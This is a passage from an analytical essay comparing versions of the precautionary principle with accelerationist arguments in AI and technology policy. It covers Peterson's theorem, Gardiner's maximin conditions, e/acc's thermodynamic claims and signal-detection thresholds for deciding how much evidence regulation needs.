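Three years after proposing that rule, Peterson published a theorem against using the precautionary principle to choose between actions. *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* (Boyer-Kassem, 2017) sets out the theorem's most general version, which has four premises.

1. Precaution: if two options could lead to equally bad fatal outcomes, the decision-maker should prefer the one less likely to do so, provided that the chances are not negligible and differ by enough.
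2. Trade-offs, which Peterson calls the Archimedean condition: if a non-fatal outcome becomes more likely relative to a better non-fatal one, some non-negligible fall in the chance of a fatal outcome exactly makes up for it.
3. Total order: the decision-maker can rank all the options consistently.
4. Dominance: if one option turns out at least as well as another whatever happens, the decision-maker does not prefer the other.

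No decision-maker can satisfy all four. Suppose that a ministry must choose between two pesticides. Pesticide A has a 50% chance of a good harvest, a 49% chance of a poor one and a 1% chance of poisoning a thousand people. For pesticide B the chances are 60%, 38% and 2%. Under the trade-off premise, there must be some figures of this kind at which the better harvest exactly compensates for the extra danger, so that the ministry is indifferent. Under the precaution premise, it must always prefer the safer pesticide, as long as the difference in danger is large enough to count. (Peterson's own proof uses rankings such as "very unlikely" instead of percentages.)

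Boyer-Kassem accepts that Peterson's argument is valid but rejects its premises. Peterson assumes that decision-makers can list the possible outcomes, whereas precaution matters most when they cannot. The trade-off premise also assumes that harvests can compensate for deaths, which many defenders of precaution deny. The precaution premise considers only the most likely fatal outcome of each option. Suppose there are two ways to repair a leaking nuclear plant. The first has a 10% chance of killing the crew in a single way, and the second could kill them in five separate ways, each with a 4% chance. The premise favours the second method, although its total risk is 20% and no cautious person would choose it.

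Peterson (2017) stood by his result in *Yes, The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent*, and Stewart (2025) has since strengthened it in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*. Stewart drops total order and dominance and allows some likelihoods and values to be incomparable. A contradiction still follows if there is even one pair of options in which the option with the clearly higher chance of catastrophe is acceptable. His precaution premise covers only options with a single catastrophic outcome each, so the repair crew example does not apply to it.

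The remaining disagreement is about whether any benefit could justify a real increase in the chance of catastrophe, which is a question of values. Most people accept that some benefit could when they drive for pleasure, but fewer would accept it when the catastrophe is human extinction. The theorem does not undermine the Rio wording, which lets governments weigh costs.

Stewart also suggests applying both kinds of reasoning in turn. Decision-makers would first identify the options that are best, counting benefits as well as harms, on at least one reasonable set of probabilities. They would then use caution to choose among those options. He mentions slowing AI research as a hard case, since it might help prevent extinction or might delay improvements in millions of lives. If reasonable estimates supported both slowing and continuing, his method would choose between them by comparing their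 worst cases.

### When to prepare for the worst

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed a narrower principle in 2006. It starts from the maximin rule, under which a decision-maker compares the worst result of each option and picks the option whose worst result is least bad. This is too cautious as a general rule. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one option yields 7 in good circumstances and 6 in bad ones, while another yields 15 in good circumstances and 5 in bad ones. Maximin selects the first option because 6 is more than 5. It does so even if good circumstances are 99% likely, in which case the first option is worth 6.99 on average and the second 14.9.

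John Rawls, who used maximin in his theory of justice, had described when it is reasonable. Gardiner adapted his criteria into four conditions.

1. Nobody can know the likelihoods, or the estimates are extremely insecure.
2. The decision-makers care relatively little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
3. The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable possible outcomes.
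4. The outcomes are realistic.

Fire insurance is an everyday example. A householder pays a modest sum to rule out a ruinous loss and need not know the exact odds of a fire. Gardiner thinks disputes over climate change are mostly about whether the conditions hold, and the same is true of disputes over AI. Suppose the cautious option is a long pause in developing the most advanced AI, and the feared outcome is human extinction.

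The likelihoods are insecure by any ordinary standard, since experts' estimates of the chance of extinction range from well below 1% to above 90%. Someone confident in a particular number will still say that the condition isn't met and that ordinary expected-value reasoning should apply. Even then, there may be a case for caution. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* describes a lack of sharp probabilities and a general reluctance to take risks as separate grounds for concentrating on bad outcomes.

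It is still disputed whether extinction from AI is a realistic threat. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that this scientific uncertainty means the threat could in theory require precautionary regulation, and criticizes opponents for treating the same uncertainty as a reason to do nothing. It also cites a Californian bill meant to prevent catastrophes from models that were "not yet known to exist". Opponents could object that this amounts to regulating fiction. That objection is weaker now because AI has advanced a long way since legislators debated the bill in 2024, but more capable models do not by themselves prove that extinction is realistic.

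Almost everyone agrees that human extinction would be unacceptable, though a few people would welcome AI as humanity's successor. But the cautious option must also have an acceptable worst case. A pause of several years would probably meet this test for society as a whole, but a permanent ban might fail it if humanity needed advanced AI to survive some other danger.

The condition about gains is the most problematic. It suits people who are comfortable with life as it is, but for a patient with lung fibrosis, the gains above the guaranteed minimum may be the rest of their life. The economist Jonathan Aldred instead interprets the condition as a claim that some outcomes are so bad that no gain can outweigh them. On that reading, the patient's hopes are important but cannot justify a risk to everyone. Accelerationists can reject this claim and still take extinction seriously, since they may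 think that a sufficiently small risk is worth taking for a large enough benefit.

The same condition assumes that the cautious option guarantees something. Insurance guarantees a payout after a fire, but a pause in one country does not stop work elsewhere, and a pause everywhere may end before anyone has learned to control the technology. Measures that sacrifice few benefits, such as a duty to report accidents, meet the condition about gains but guarantee little. A strict and lasting worldwide ban would come closer to a guarantee but would sacrifice far more benefits. Gardiner's conditions therefore do not clearly justify any particular AI policy, but they show what its supporters have to establish.

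### Proportion and consistency

Steel considers Gardiner's principle close to trivial because its conditions make the decision easy. Nearly any sensible rule supports a measure that sacrifices little and is sure to prevent a catastrophe. When those conditions don't hold, rules that all sound precautionary can lead to different choices.

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson gives the example of a dying lake. Adding iron acetate might save it, be unnecessary or fail, and in every case would harm animals that drink the water. Hansson values the death of the lake at −12 and the harm to the animals at −5. The worst result is then −17 with treatment and −12 without it, so maximin favours leaving the lake untreated. The minimax regret rule compares each result with the best one achievable in the same circumstances. Treatment that is unnecessary or fails falls short by 5, but not treating a lake that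 treatment would have saved falls short by 7, so this rule favours treatment. Minimax regret counts lost benefits as losses, so it suits accelerationists better than maximin does.

Steel's own version starts from the weak form of the principle. Decision-makers then specify the harm, the evidence and the precaution, much as in Randall's formula. The precaution must also be proportionate, meaning that it passes two tests.

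The consistency test requires that the version of the principle used to recommend a precaution not also recommend against it. His example is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. If a possible catastrophe were enough to justify the war, the catastrophes that the war might cause would be enough to forbid it. The efficiency test requires decision-makers to choose the least costly precaution that passes the first test.

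To apply the method, a government first picks a safety target, such as avoiding an irreversible catastrophe from AI, and treats failure to meet it as the harm. It then looks for the lowest standard of evidence that yields consistent advice. If a conceivable story is enough evidence, a pause fails, because it could conceivably let a reckless developer take the lead. The government would then have to raise the standard, perhaps by requiring a causal mechanism that specialists can describe and defend. A pause would pass only if the case that pausing leads to catastrophe did not also meet that standard. Compulsory testing before release might pass even if a pause did not.

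This method answers Sunstein's objection because it applies the same test to the precaution as to the danger. Somebody must still choose the safety target, and people who disagree about how much risk is tolerable will choose different ones. But the method at least prevents them from demanding strict proof of the harms they doubt while accepting rumours about the harms they fear.

### One decision or all of them

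Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne describe "survival stories", the ways in which humanity might survive powerful AI. In one of them, people ban it. In a reply to their article, Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, doubts that the precautionary principle would lead politicians to do so, because what it recommends depends on whether they apply it to one decision or to many. Careful wording of the principle may not fix this problem.

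Suppose each new AI system adds a 0.1% chance of human extinction, and the principle applies only to risks of at least 1%. No single release reaches the threshold, and since each offers benefits, officials who consider releases one at a time will approve them all. After a hundred releases, the combined chance is about 9.5%. Officials who considered the whole series at the start would have called for caution. Vredenburgh, drawing on work by the philosopher Johanna Thoma, adds that real thresholds are vague, so even officials who know they are near the limit can tell themselves that one more release makes no difference.

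The problem is worse where the danger builds gradually. Vredenburgh compares this buildup to a financial crisis, in which banks reduce their cash reserves over decades and appear sound until a shock exposes them all. AI systems that spread through armies, markets and governments could weaken society in the same way, even if no single deployment looks reckless. She recommends monitoring the resilience of the whole system, as central banks do with stress tests.

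Rules with a threshold are especially vulnerable to this problem. A plain expected-value calculation, by contrast, would count a 0.1% chance of killing eight billion people as eight million expected deaths each time, and few products would be worth that. Defenders of precaution could also limit the total risk from a programme, much as radiation rules cap a worker's dose over a year, but nobody can measure the risk of an AI system the way a dosimeter measures radiation.

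Vredenburgh expects politicians to take the narrow view, given their short-term thinking about climate change. Cappelen and his colleagues think an accident is more likely than careful reflection to lead to a ban. Vredenburgh replies that a regulator who left safety rules loose in the hope of a useful accident would be using the accident's victims as a mere means. The accident would also have to be severe enough to lead to a ban without being the catastrophe the ban was meant to prevent.

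## What do accelerationists claim?

In technology policy, accelerationists want faster technical progress because they expect it to make people healthier, richer and freer. Philosophers had already used the word "accelerationism" for a group of theories about capitalism, and some of the theorists hoped that speeding capitalism up would bring it down.

### The philosophers' sense

In *Anti-Oedipus* (1972), Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari argued that capitalism dissolves old customs and hierarchies. They asked whether revolutionaries should withdraw from the world market or "accelerate the process". According to an essay in the art journal e-flux, they eventually advised caution because too much speed could lead to total destruction. The critic Benjamin Noys later named this tendency accelerationism to criticize people who welcome the worst effects of capitalism because they expect those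 effects to destroy it.

The British philosopher Nick Land took up the idea in the 1990s without the caution. He saw capitalism as the real agent of history, regarded politics and morality as obstacles to it, and expected machine intelligence eventually to discard humans. In the 2010s Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams moved the idea back to the left. They argued that capitalism now holds technology back, and that the left should take over capitalism's systems of production, finance and logistics for collective purposes. The e-flux essay argues that Land confuses speed with acceleration, which differ because a society can move fast without changing direction.

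Some far-right extremists use the same word for violence intended to make society collapse, which has nothing to do with technology policy.

Policy accelerationists have borrowed more from Land than from the left. Andreessen takes from him the phrase "techno-capital machine", meaning the way markets and inventions reinforce each other. But Andreessen insists that this process benefits people, whereas Land expected it to eliminate them.

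### Five versions of the policy

The policy strand of accelerationism began as a reply to the precautionary principle. *The Proactionary Principle*, by the philosopher Max More, drew on a 2004 summit of the Extropy Institute, a group that hoped technology would overcome ageing and other human limits. In *Permissionless Innovation*, Thierer (2016) defended a similar default of allowing innovation, both for the internet and for newer products such as drones and driverless cars. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, applied the idea to AI in *Ten Ways the Precautionary Principle Undermines Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2019).

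Someone calling himself Beff Jezos introduced effective accelerationism, or e/acc, in a May 2022 tweet quoted in The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*. *Forbes* later identified him as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google. The name plays on effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good. Many of them fear an AI catastrophe. The fullest early account of e/acc's reasoning is *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, which Beff Jezos and bayeslord, another pseudonymous writer, published in July 2022. Andreessen's manifesto followed in October 2023 and lists both men among its "patron saints".

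| Version | What it permits | What it lets the state prevent |
|---|---|---|
| More, 2004 | Any technology, until those who want a restriction prove their case | Harms that are both severe and significantly probable |
| Thierer, 2016 | Experiments with new technologies and business models, by default | Harms that are highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible and catastrophic |
| ITIF, 2019 | Most uses of AI, without prior approval | More than minor harms that markets, courts and existing laws will not control |
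| Beff Jezos and bayeslord, 2022 | Whatever the market makes of a new technology | None named |
| Andreessen, 2023 | Technical progress of every kind, including AI | No technological harm named |

More's rule gives unclear guidance when the stakes are highest. He wants officials to consider a restriction only if the harm is both severe and significantly probable, but he also tells them to prefer measures with a high expected value. Suppose specialists put the chance that a technology will kill a billion people at one in 200. The expected loss is five million lives, so a cheap safeguard would have an enormous expected value. But many people would not call one in 200 a significant probability, and by that standard officials should not consider the safeguard at all. More also ranks immediate threats above distant ones, more certain threats above less certain ones, and irreversible effects above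 temporary ones. He does not say how to rank a threat that is irreversible but distant and uncertain, which is how many people see the danger from AI.

Thierer allows a light version of precaution for the worst cases. He gives restrictions on uranium and bazookas as reasonable examples, but neither fits his own criteria well. Most bazooka owners would probably never fire at anyone, and a single bazooka cannot cause a societal catastrophe. Governments restrict such weapons because even a few misuses would do too much harm. Thierer also sees a stronger case for prudence about human cloning and genetic experiments, which could change what it means to be human.

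Thierer wants a rigorous benefit-cost analysis of every restriction. When nobody can estimate the probabilities, this requirement means that a restriction's supporters lose by default. The weak form of the precautionary principle is meant to prevent that result.

ITIF is the most specific about AI. It objects to bans on autonomous weapons, to a national board that would license major algorithms and to the European Union's right to human review of important automated decisions. As evidence against human review, it cites a test in which 20 lawyers and an AI system each checked five confidentiality agreements for risks. The lawyers took 92 minutes on average and scored 85% for accuracy, while the system took 26 seconds and scored 94%. If a lawyer has to repeat the system's work, no time is saved. But the system belonged to LawGeex, a company that automates contract review. And the European rule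 covers only decisions with legal or similarly significant effects on a person, which usually excludes checking a confidentiality agreement.

ITIF accepts a good deal of regulation, including minimum safety standards for driverless cars and the FDA's oversight of medical software. It would also punish companies that use AI negligently, with penalties that rise with the harm. It would hold the operator responsible rather than the developer, because the operator decides how to use the system. That makes sense for a bank using loan software, but less sense for a general-purpose model whose behaviour depends heavily on training the operator never saw.

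ITIF also concedes that the precautionary principle makes sense for nuclear power, where a mistake can be catastrophic. Andreessen holds nearly the opposite view. He says opponents of civilian nuclear power invented the principle to stop it, and that this may have been the worst mistake Western society has made in his lifetime. His history is wrong, since the West German officials who developed the principle were worried about forests and the North Sea. His complaint about the harm done by abandoning reactors is more serious, and Sunstein made a similar point about countries that burn more coal instead.

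Andreessen's manifesto is also harder to defend because of its long list of enemies, which includes "sustainability", "trust and safety" and "risk management". Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) argues that he would have made a powerful case about the risks of slowing innovation if he had stopped before the list.

One of the better accelerationist arguments relies on an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that the creators of a technology capture only about 2% of its economic value. The rest goes to everyone else, so companies have too little reason to invent things, and delay makes this worse. However, the same reasoning applies to harm. A company can lose no more than it owns, so it would bear only a small part of the cost of a catastrophe and has too little reason to prevent one.

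### The case for speed

The case these writers share is stronger than any one of their texts. It has six premises.

1. Technical progress produced most of the modern gains in health and wealth.
2. People could not foresee many of its benefits.
3. Central authorities judge new technologies badly.
4. Delay costs lives.
5. Restrictions tend to outlast the reasons for them.
6. A death caused by delay matters as much as a death caused by a technology.

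Therefore, governments should allow new technologies by default, and anyone who wants a restriction should have to justify it. The first five premises are empirical and the sixth is moral. More and Thierer add another moral premise, that the freedom to experiment is itself valuable.

The first premise is hard to dispute. Andreessen cites vaccines, electric light and the Green Revolution, which raised harvests in poor countries. But public campaigns vaccinated children, governments and foundations paid for much of the Green Revolution, and cities chlorinated their water. The record is therefore better evidence for the benefits of technology than for leaving it to the market.

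Max More claims that widespread precaution would have prevented chlorinated water, electricity and X-rays. A rule requiring proof of no harm might have done so. The Rio wording would not have stopped chlorination, which was a cheap measure against a serious and proven threat. X-rays complicate his argument because many early users suffered burns and cancers. Shielding and dose limits later made X-rays much safer without ending their use.

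The internet, which grew out of research that American defence agencies funded, illustrates the second premise. ITIF argues that a ban on autonomous weapons would likewise deprive civilians of some useful inventions. But people also fail to foresee harms, as they did with asbestos, so unpredictability supports a policy of speed only if the surprises are mostly good. ITIF claims they are, saying that the overwhelming majority of innovations help society and pose modest, reversible risks. That is plausible as an average, but an average can't be used to determine whether a particular technology is an exception.

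For the third premise, Andreessen relies on the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that the knowledge an economy needs is scattered among millions of people and that no central planner can collect it. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* adds that information degrades as it passes up a hierarchy, and that officials use simple models of chaotic systems. The *Notes* also cite the geneticist Ronald Fisher's theorem that natural selection raises average fitness faster when fitness varies more. By analogy, a society should try many approaches and keep the best. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made a similar argument for trial and error. But selection works by eliminating failures, and it improves a population only if those failures do not destroy the rest of it.

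Another limit of Hayek's argument is that prices reflect the knowledge of buyers and sellers but can leave out harm to third parties, as when a factory pollutes a river. A regulator also needs far less knowledge to demand a safety test than to plan an economy.

Officials and activists have worried about the wrong things. ITIF cites a New Jersey town that in 1982 banned pedestrians from wearing a Sony Walkman while crossing the street. It also cites a 2005 warning by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, that radio chips would turn American passports into "terrorist beacons", and notes that this never happened. However, the State Department added shielding and an electronic lock to the passports after such criticism, so the warning may look like a false alarm because people acted on it.

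The fourth premise is true wherever the technology works and does less harm than it prevents. ITIF cites research suggesting that genetically modified crops could have prevented thousands of deaths from malnutrition in African countries that delayed approving the crops. Estimates of how many people would die because of a delay in AI depend heavily on their assumptions.

The evidence for the fifth premise is mixed. A 2013 Washington, D.C., law required a licensed driver in the front seat of every driverless car. ITIF concedes that this may have been reasonable at the time but says it locked in a standard that would exclude disabled people who cannot drive. Established businesses also have reasons to keep competitors out. In 2017 a New York taxi association asked the state to ban driverless cars for 50 years. But ITIF reports that California required a driver during tests in 2014 and dropped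 the requirement in 2018, once the technology had improved. The United States also loosened its rules on recombinant DNA as evidence of safety accumulated.

*The Proactionary Principle* (2005), a later version of More's text, proposes that whoever makes a decision should also set a trigger for revisiting it, far enough ahead for conditions to have changed. If restrictions can expire this way, their tendency to last is a reason to put an end date on them rather than avoid them.

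The moral premise is reasonable for a drug regulator, since approving a harmful drug and delaying a good one both kill patients. Andreessen's charge of murder goes much further, because most people think killing someone is worse than failing to save them. Consent also matters, and nobody can ask eight billion people whether they accept a risk from AI.

Even if all six premises are true, they support only a default that allows exceptions. The historical premises are based on technologies whose failures society survived, and they cannot show that society will survive the failures of every future technology. ITIF implicitly accepts this by making an exception for nuclear power, so its case for speed in AI depends on AI not being another exception. To argue that it isn't, ITIF mostly quotes two confident experts. One compares the chance of building a hostile superintelligence to that of accidentally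 building a space station from Lego, and the other says that such an AI has "no chance" of subduing mankind. ITIF's main examples in 2019 were systems for narrow jobs, such as recognising faces and delivering parcels, which are poor evidence about systems that can do many jobs without supervision.

### The argument from thermodynamics

The founders of e/acc also have an argument based on thermodynamics rather than the historical record. Living things and machines use up free energy, which is energy available to do work, and give off waste heat. This increases entropy, roughly a measure of disorder.

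In the late 1990s the physicists Christopher Jarzynski and Gavin Crooks derived exact results for systems that an outside force drives away from equilibrium. One of these results compares the probability of a process with that of its exact reversal:

P(forward) / P(reverse) = e^(Q/kT)

Here Q is the heat the process gives off, T is the temperature of the surroundings and k is Boltzmann's constant. If Q is ten times kT, the process is about 22,000 times as likely as its reversal. Processes that give off a lot of heat therefore hardly ever run backwards.

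The physicist Jeremy England built on this work. He suggested that matter with a steady supply of energy may gradually settle into arrangements that absorb and release energy well, because the changes that release the most heat are the hardest to undo. He called this dissipative adaptation and proposed that it might partly explain life.

Beff Jezos and bayeslord conclude that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy and turns it into more entropy. They treat evolution, intelligence and capitalism as further stages of this process. Their movement, e/acc, aims to follow the "will of the universe" by speeding the process up. Guillaume Verdon, who writes as Beff Jezos, has also put this in religious terms, saying in a post quoted in Reason's *Guillaume Verdon* (2024) that e/acc was building "the conduit for the thermodynamic god that created us".

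The physics does not imply that civilisations must grow. The formula compares a process with its own reversal and does not rank different futures. Burning paper gives off plenty of heat, for example, but books can sit in a library for centuries because nothing sets them alight. England's idea is a hypothesis about how some kinds of matter behave under some energy supplies. The *Notes* also change what the process produces. They first describe matter turning free energy into entropy, but when they describe the movement's goal, civilisation turns it into "utility". The two are different, since a forest fire produces a great deal of entropy but very little utility.

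Critics object most to deriving what people should do from what physical systems tend to do. The philosopher David Hume pointed out in the eighteenth century that a description of how things are doesn't imply how they ought to be without a further premise about values. A reader commenting on the *Notes* imagines a doctor who could treat a woman's cancer but refuses, explaining that the universe wills her to die so that the nutrients in her body can feed younger living things. He may be right about the nutrients, but that gives him no reason to let her die.

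A more modest version of the argument avoids this objection by taking the wish to survive as its premise about values. Societies that use energy and intelligence well may outcompete those that do not, so anyone who wants their society to last should support growth. But the *Notes* express no particular loyalty to biological life, and Verdon counts himself among the "post-humanists" who expect intelligence to move into other materials. The survivors of the competition may therefore not be human, and people who want humanity to last have no reason to help them win. The historical case for speed does not depend on this physics.

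### Recent arguments

*AI and Accelerationism with Marc Andreessen* (Andreessen and Ellis, 2025), a podcast from August 2025, returns to e/acc's thermodynamic roots. In it, Andreessen also argues that AI is best understood as code and that today's fears about it mirror the debates over nuclear power. Describing AI as code makes restrictions sound like censorship, but governments already regulate the code that flies aircraft or controls pacemakers because of what that code does. The nuclear comparison helps accelerationists more if they mean reactors than bombs, since no government leaves nuclear weapons to the market.

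In the same month David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, argued that predictions of doom had been wrong. He said they had assumed that one leading model would improve itself and leave the rest far behind, whereas the best models were performing at similar levels. His point counts against the fear that a single company will suddenly dominate the world, but it does not show that a group of companies advancing at similar speed is safe. Accelerationists also took their case into elections that August, when the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman helped to fund a political group, Leading the Future, with more than $100 million. The group opposes a patchwork of state AI laws, partly because it believes this would help China.

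Verdon's main political worry, which he discusses in Manifold's *Beff Jezos and Effective Accelerationism*, an interview for the documentary *Machine God*, is that fear of AI will concentrate power. The worry is reasonable, because any authority strong enough to license or halt AI everywhere could abuse that strength. But power can also concentrate without regulation, because few companies can afford to train the most advanced models.

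Verdon proposes spreading AI widely. His interview with Reason discusses a "Second Amendment for AI", by analogy with the American right to bear arms. The analogy implies that AI can be dangerous, and it depends on people with AI being able to defend themselves against others who have it. That may be true in computer security, where defenders can use AI to find and repair flaws before attackers exploit them. It is less likely to be true of an engineered virus, which can spread faster than anyone can make a vaccine. The programmer Vitalik Buterin's alternative, d/acc, would also spread power widely but would prioritise technologies that favour defence.

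## How much evidence should be needed before restricting a technology?

Apart from their most extreme members, both camps accept that strong enough evidence of harm can justify restricting a technology, but they disagree about how strong it has to be. In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that how strong evidence needs to be depends on how serious a mistake would be. For example, people should want more certainty that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

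Rudner and his successors did not explain how to calculate the right amount of evidence. *Adjusting Inferential Thresholds to Reflect Non-Epistemic Values* (Kaivanto and Steel 2019) proposes using signal detection theory, which medical researchers use to decide what test result should count as a sign of disease. *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle* (Kaivanto 2025) applies the same theory to the regulation of AI.

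### A noisy test and a cutoff

Suppose an agency gives every new chemical a toxicity score based on an animal test. Harmless chemicals average 0 and harmful ones average 1, and the scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The two curves overlap, so a chemical that scores 0.8 could belong to either group. The distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, measures how well the test separates the groups. Here the distance is 1, so a randomly chosen harmful chemical outscores a randomly chosen harmless one only 76% of the time.

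The agency chooses a cutoff and restricts every chemical that scores above it. A lower cutoff catches more harmful chemicals but also causes more false alarms. To find the best cutoff, the agency needs to know how good or bad each of four outcomes would be: a false alarm, a missed hazard, a correct restriction and a correct approval.

Each mistake should be measured by how much more it costs than the correct decision. Kaivanto and Steel take an example from a 1991 study of tests for lead poisoning. A missed case cost $6,159, but a detected case still cost $4,361, so missing it added $1,798. A false alarm cost $168 and a correct all-clear cost $63, a difference of $105. Missing a case therefore added about 17 times as much cost as a false alarm.

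Let F be the extra cost of a false alarm, M the extra cost of a missed hazard, and p the prior probability of harm, meaning its probability before the test. The likelihood ratio of a score is how many times likelier that score is for a harmful technology than for a harmless one. To keep the expected cost as low as possible, the agency should restrict a technology when this ratio is above

L* = [(1 − p) / p] × [F / M]

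The first bracket is the prior odds that the technology is harmless, and the second is the ratio of the error costs. For two bell curves of equal width whose averages are d standard deviations apart, the cutoff score is

x* = (ln L*) / d + d / 2

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and the scale starts from the average score of a harmless technology.

### What the costs do to the cutoff

Suppose that 10% of new technologies are harmful, so the prior odds of harmlessness are 9 to 1, and that the averages are one standard deviation apart. If the two errors are equally bad, L* is 9 and the cutoff is ln 9 + 0.5, or about 2.7. The agency then restricts only about 4.5% of the harmful technologies. The test is too weak to justify restricting more, since even a score of 1, the average for a harmful technology, raises the probability of harm only from 10% to about 15%. When the errors are equally bad,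 the agency should restrict a technology only if it is more likely than not to be harmful, which is also the usual standard of proof in civil trials.

If missing a hazard is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, L* falls to 0.09 and the cutoff to about −1.9. The agency now restricts nearly all the harmful technologies, but also about 97% of the harmless ones. It restricts anything with more than about a 1% chance of being harmful.

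| Cost of a missed hazard, relative to a false alarm | Distance between averages | Cutoff | Harmful technologies restricted | Harmless technologies restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1 | 2.7 | 4.5% | 0.35% |
| Equal | 2 | 2.1 | 46% | 1.8% |
| 10 times | 1 | 0.4 | 73% | 35% |
| 10 times | 2 | 0.9 | 85% | 17% |
| 100 times | 1 | −1.9 | 99.8% | 97% |
| 100 times | 2 | −0.2 | 99% | 58% |

When a missed hazard causes 100 times as much loss, the poorer test lowers the expected loss by less than 1% compared with restricting everything untested, while the better test lowers it by about 27%. This difference supports Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), who argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that regulators should first make it easier to identify and study AI's risks. They warn that demands for very strong evidence can delay regulation, as they did in the debates over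 tobacco and fossil fuels.

### Why one standard does not suit every decision

Many scientific fields accept an effect only if chance alone would produce such a strong result less than 5% of the time. In the example with the poorer test, this convention puts the cutoff at about 1.6 and misses 74% of the harmful technologies. That cutoff would be best only if a missed hazard were about 2.9 times as bad as a false alarm. A finding of "no significant evidence of harm" may therefore mean little when the study was small and the possible harm is large. *The Precautionary Principle as a Heuristic Patch* (Kaivanto and Kwon, 2015) describes precaution as a correction for this fixed convention, which ignores how bad each kind of error is.

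Drug regulators also have to decide how much evidence to require. Montazerhodjat and Lo calculated how much risk of approving an ineffective drug a regulator should accept, given the severity of the disease. The usual limit is 2.5%. For pancreatic cancer, they put the best limit at 27.9%, because patients without a good treatment lose so much when a regulator rejects a useful drug. For prostate cancer, which is less deadly, they found the usual limit too lenient.

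The philosopher Richard Jeffrey argued against Rudner in 1956 that scientists should report probabilities and leave others to accept or reject hypotheses. That would keep a toxicologist's views about how serious a mistake would be out of the toxicology, but a regulator would still have to decide what probability of harm justifies a restriction.

### Two weak principles from one rule

Since 2013 a European industry group has promoted an innovation principle, under which lawmakers must assess how a regulation would affect innovation. Its weak form requires them to count the benefits people lose when a government wrongly restricts something. Under weak precaution, they should not wait for certainty before taking worthwhile measures. Kaivanto shows that both weak principles follow from the cutoff rule, at opposite extremes.

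When missing a hazard would be harmful enough, the cutoff is so low that almost any score leads to a restriction, so the agency has no reason to wait for the test. When a false alarm would be harmful enough, the cutoff is so high that almost no score leads to a restriction, and the agency can approve the technology immediately. Between these extremes, the evidence can change the decision, so Kaivanto recommends waiting and monitoring.

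Because most of the technologies are harmless, the agency is more easily led to allow almost everything than to restrict almost everything. Suppose that "almost any" means 99.6% of cases, which is close to the tolerance in Kaivanto's illustrations. With a 10% prior probability of hazard and the poorer test, a missed hazard must be about 210 times as bad as a false alarm before the agency restricts almost everything. It allows almost everything once a false alarm is 2.6 times as bad as a missed hazard.

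The amount of evidence needed also depends on the restriction, since a ban and a warning label have different drawbacks. Kaivanto illustrates the harms a restriction can cause with the international phase-out of CFCs, the refrigerants that damaged the ozone layer. Some of the substitutes proved toxic to laboratory animals, and some cost much more, which slowed the spread of refrigeration in poor countries. A full calculation counts such harms against a restriction, whether or not the restriction was correct.

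The OECD's *The PP and innovation* also holds that governments can overcome the tension between precaution and innovation, at least partly. However, Kaivanto's result removes only the logical conflict, so two officials who both accept the weak principles can still reach opposite decisions if they estimate the costs differently.

The strong forms do conflict. They rest on what psychologists call protected values, which people refuse to trade for any amount of something else. Someone may hold that no economic gain can justify the extinction of a species. In the formula this makes M infinite and L* zero, so the agency must restrict the technology whatever the test result. If lost innovation has infinite cost instead, the agency must allow the technology whatever the result. If both costs are infinite, their ratio is undefined, and no amount of evidence can settle the matter. Kaivanto counts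 ITIF's 2019 report on AI among the strong forms, which seems too harsh, since ITIF accepts a good deal of AI regulation, as well as precaution for nuclear power.

### When people distrust the science

If the two bell curves coincide, each test result is equally likely whether the technology is harmful or safe, so the test provides no information. A person who thinks scientists are biased or incompetent will treat their results as uninformative too. The decision then depends on whether allowing the technology has a greater expected loss than restricting it. People who share the same prior will disagree about this only if they disagree about how bad each mistake would be.

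For example, suppose two citizens both think there is a 10% chance of harm. One thinks a missed hazard is 8 times as bad as a false alarm, and the other thinks it is 10 times as bad. If both trust the poorer test, their cutoffs are 0.6 and 0.4, and they disagree about roughly 8 technologies in every 100. If neither trusts it, this small difference between two moderate views makes them disagree about every technology. The first will allow them all and the second will restrict them all, because at a 10% chance of harm, restricting is better only if a missed hazard is more than 9 times as bad as a false alarm.

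Distrust of companies' evidence may be reasonable. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) describes "information capture", in which regulated companies gain control of decisions through the volume and technical complexity of the information they supply. Independent testing would therefore improve the evidence and give people on both sides a reason to accept it.

### Regulatory sandboxes

A regulatory sandbox is a limited trial of a new product under a regulator's supervision. Companies get advice and sometimes temporary exemptions from rules, and the regulator learns how the product works in practice. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025) quotes the OECD's definition of sandboxes as "controlled experiments with selected participants over defined periods of time". Britain's financial regulator popularised the idea with a sandbox for financial start-ups in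 2016, and the country's medicines regulator opened one for medical AI in 2024.

In Kaivanto's model, a sandbox limits the possible harm while the evidence improves. Suppose a company wants to sell an AI system that reads hospital scans, and that wrongly approving it nationwide would do 100 times as much harm as wrongly rejecting it. In a six-month trial at three hospitals, a bad system can harm only those hospitals' patients, and doctors can stop using it.

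A trial reduces the loss from a missed hazard more than the loss from a false alarm, because turning away a good system at this stage could still deprive the whole country of it. The cutoff for entering the trial depends on the ratio of the first loss to the second. If that ratio falls from 100 to 10, the cutoff rises from −1.9 to 0.4, and the regulator turns away 35% of harmless systems instead of 97%. It also lets in 27% of harmful systems, which is tolerable only because the trial limits the damage.

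The trial also produces better evidence for the decision about national release. If it doubles the distance between the averages, the regulator can approve 42% of harmless systems, up from 3%, and still stop about 99% of harmful ones.

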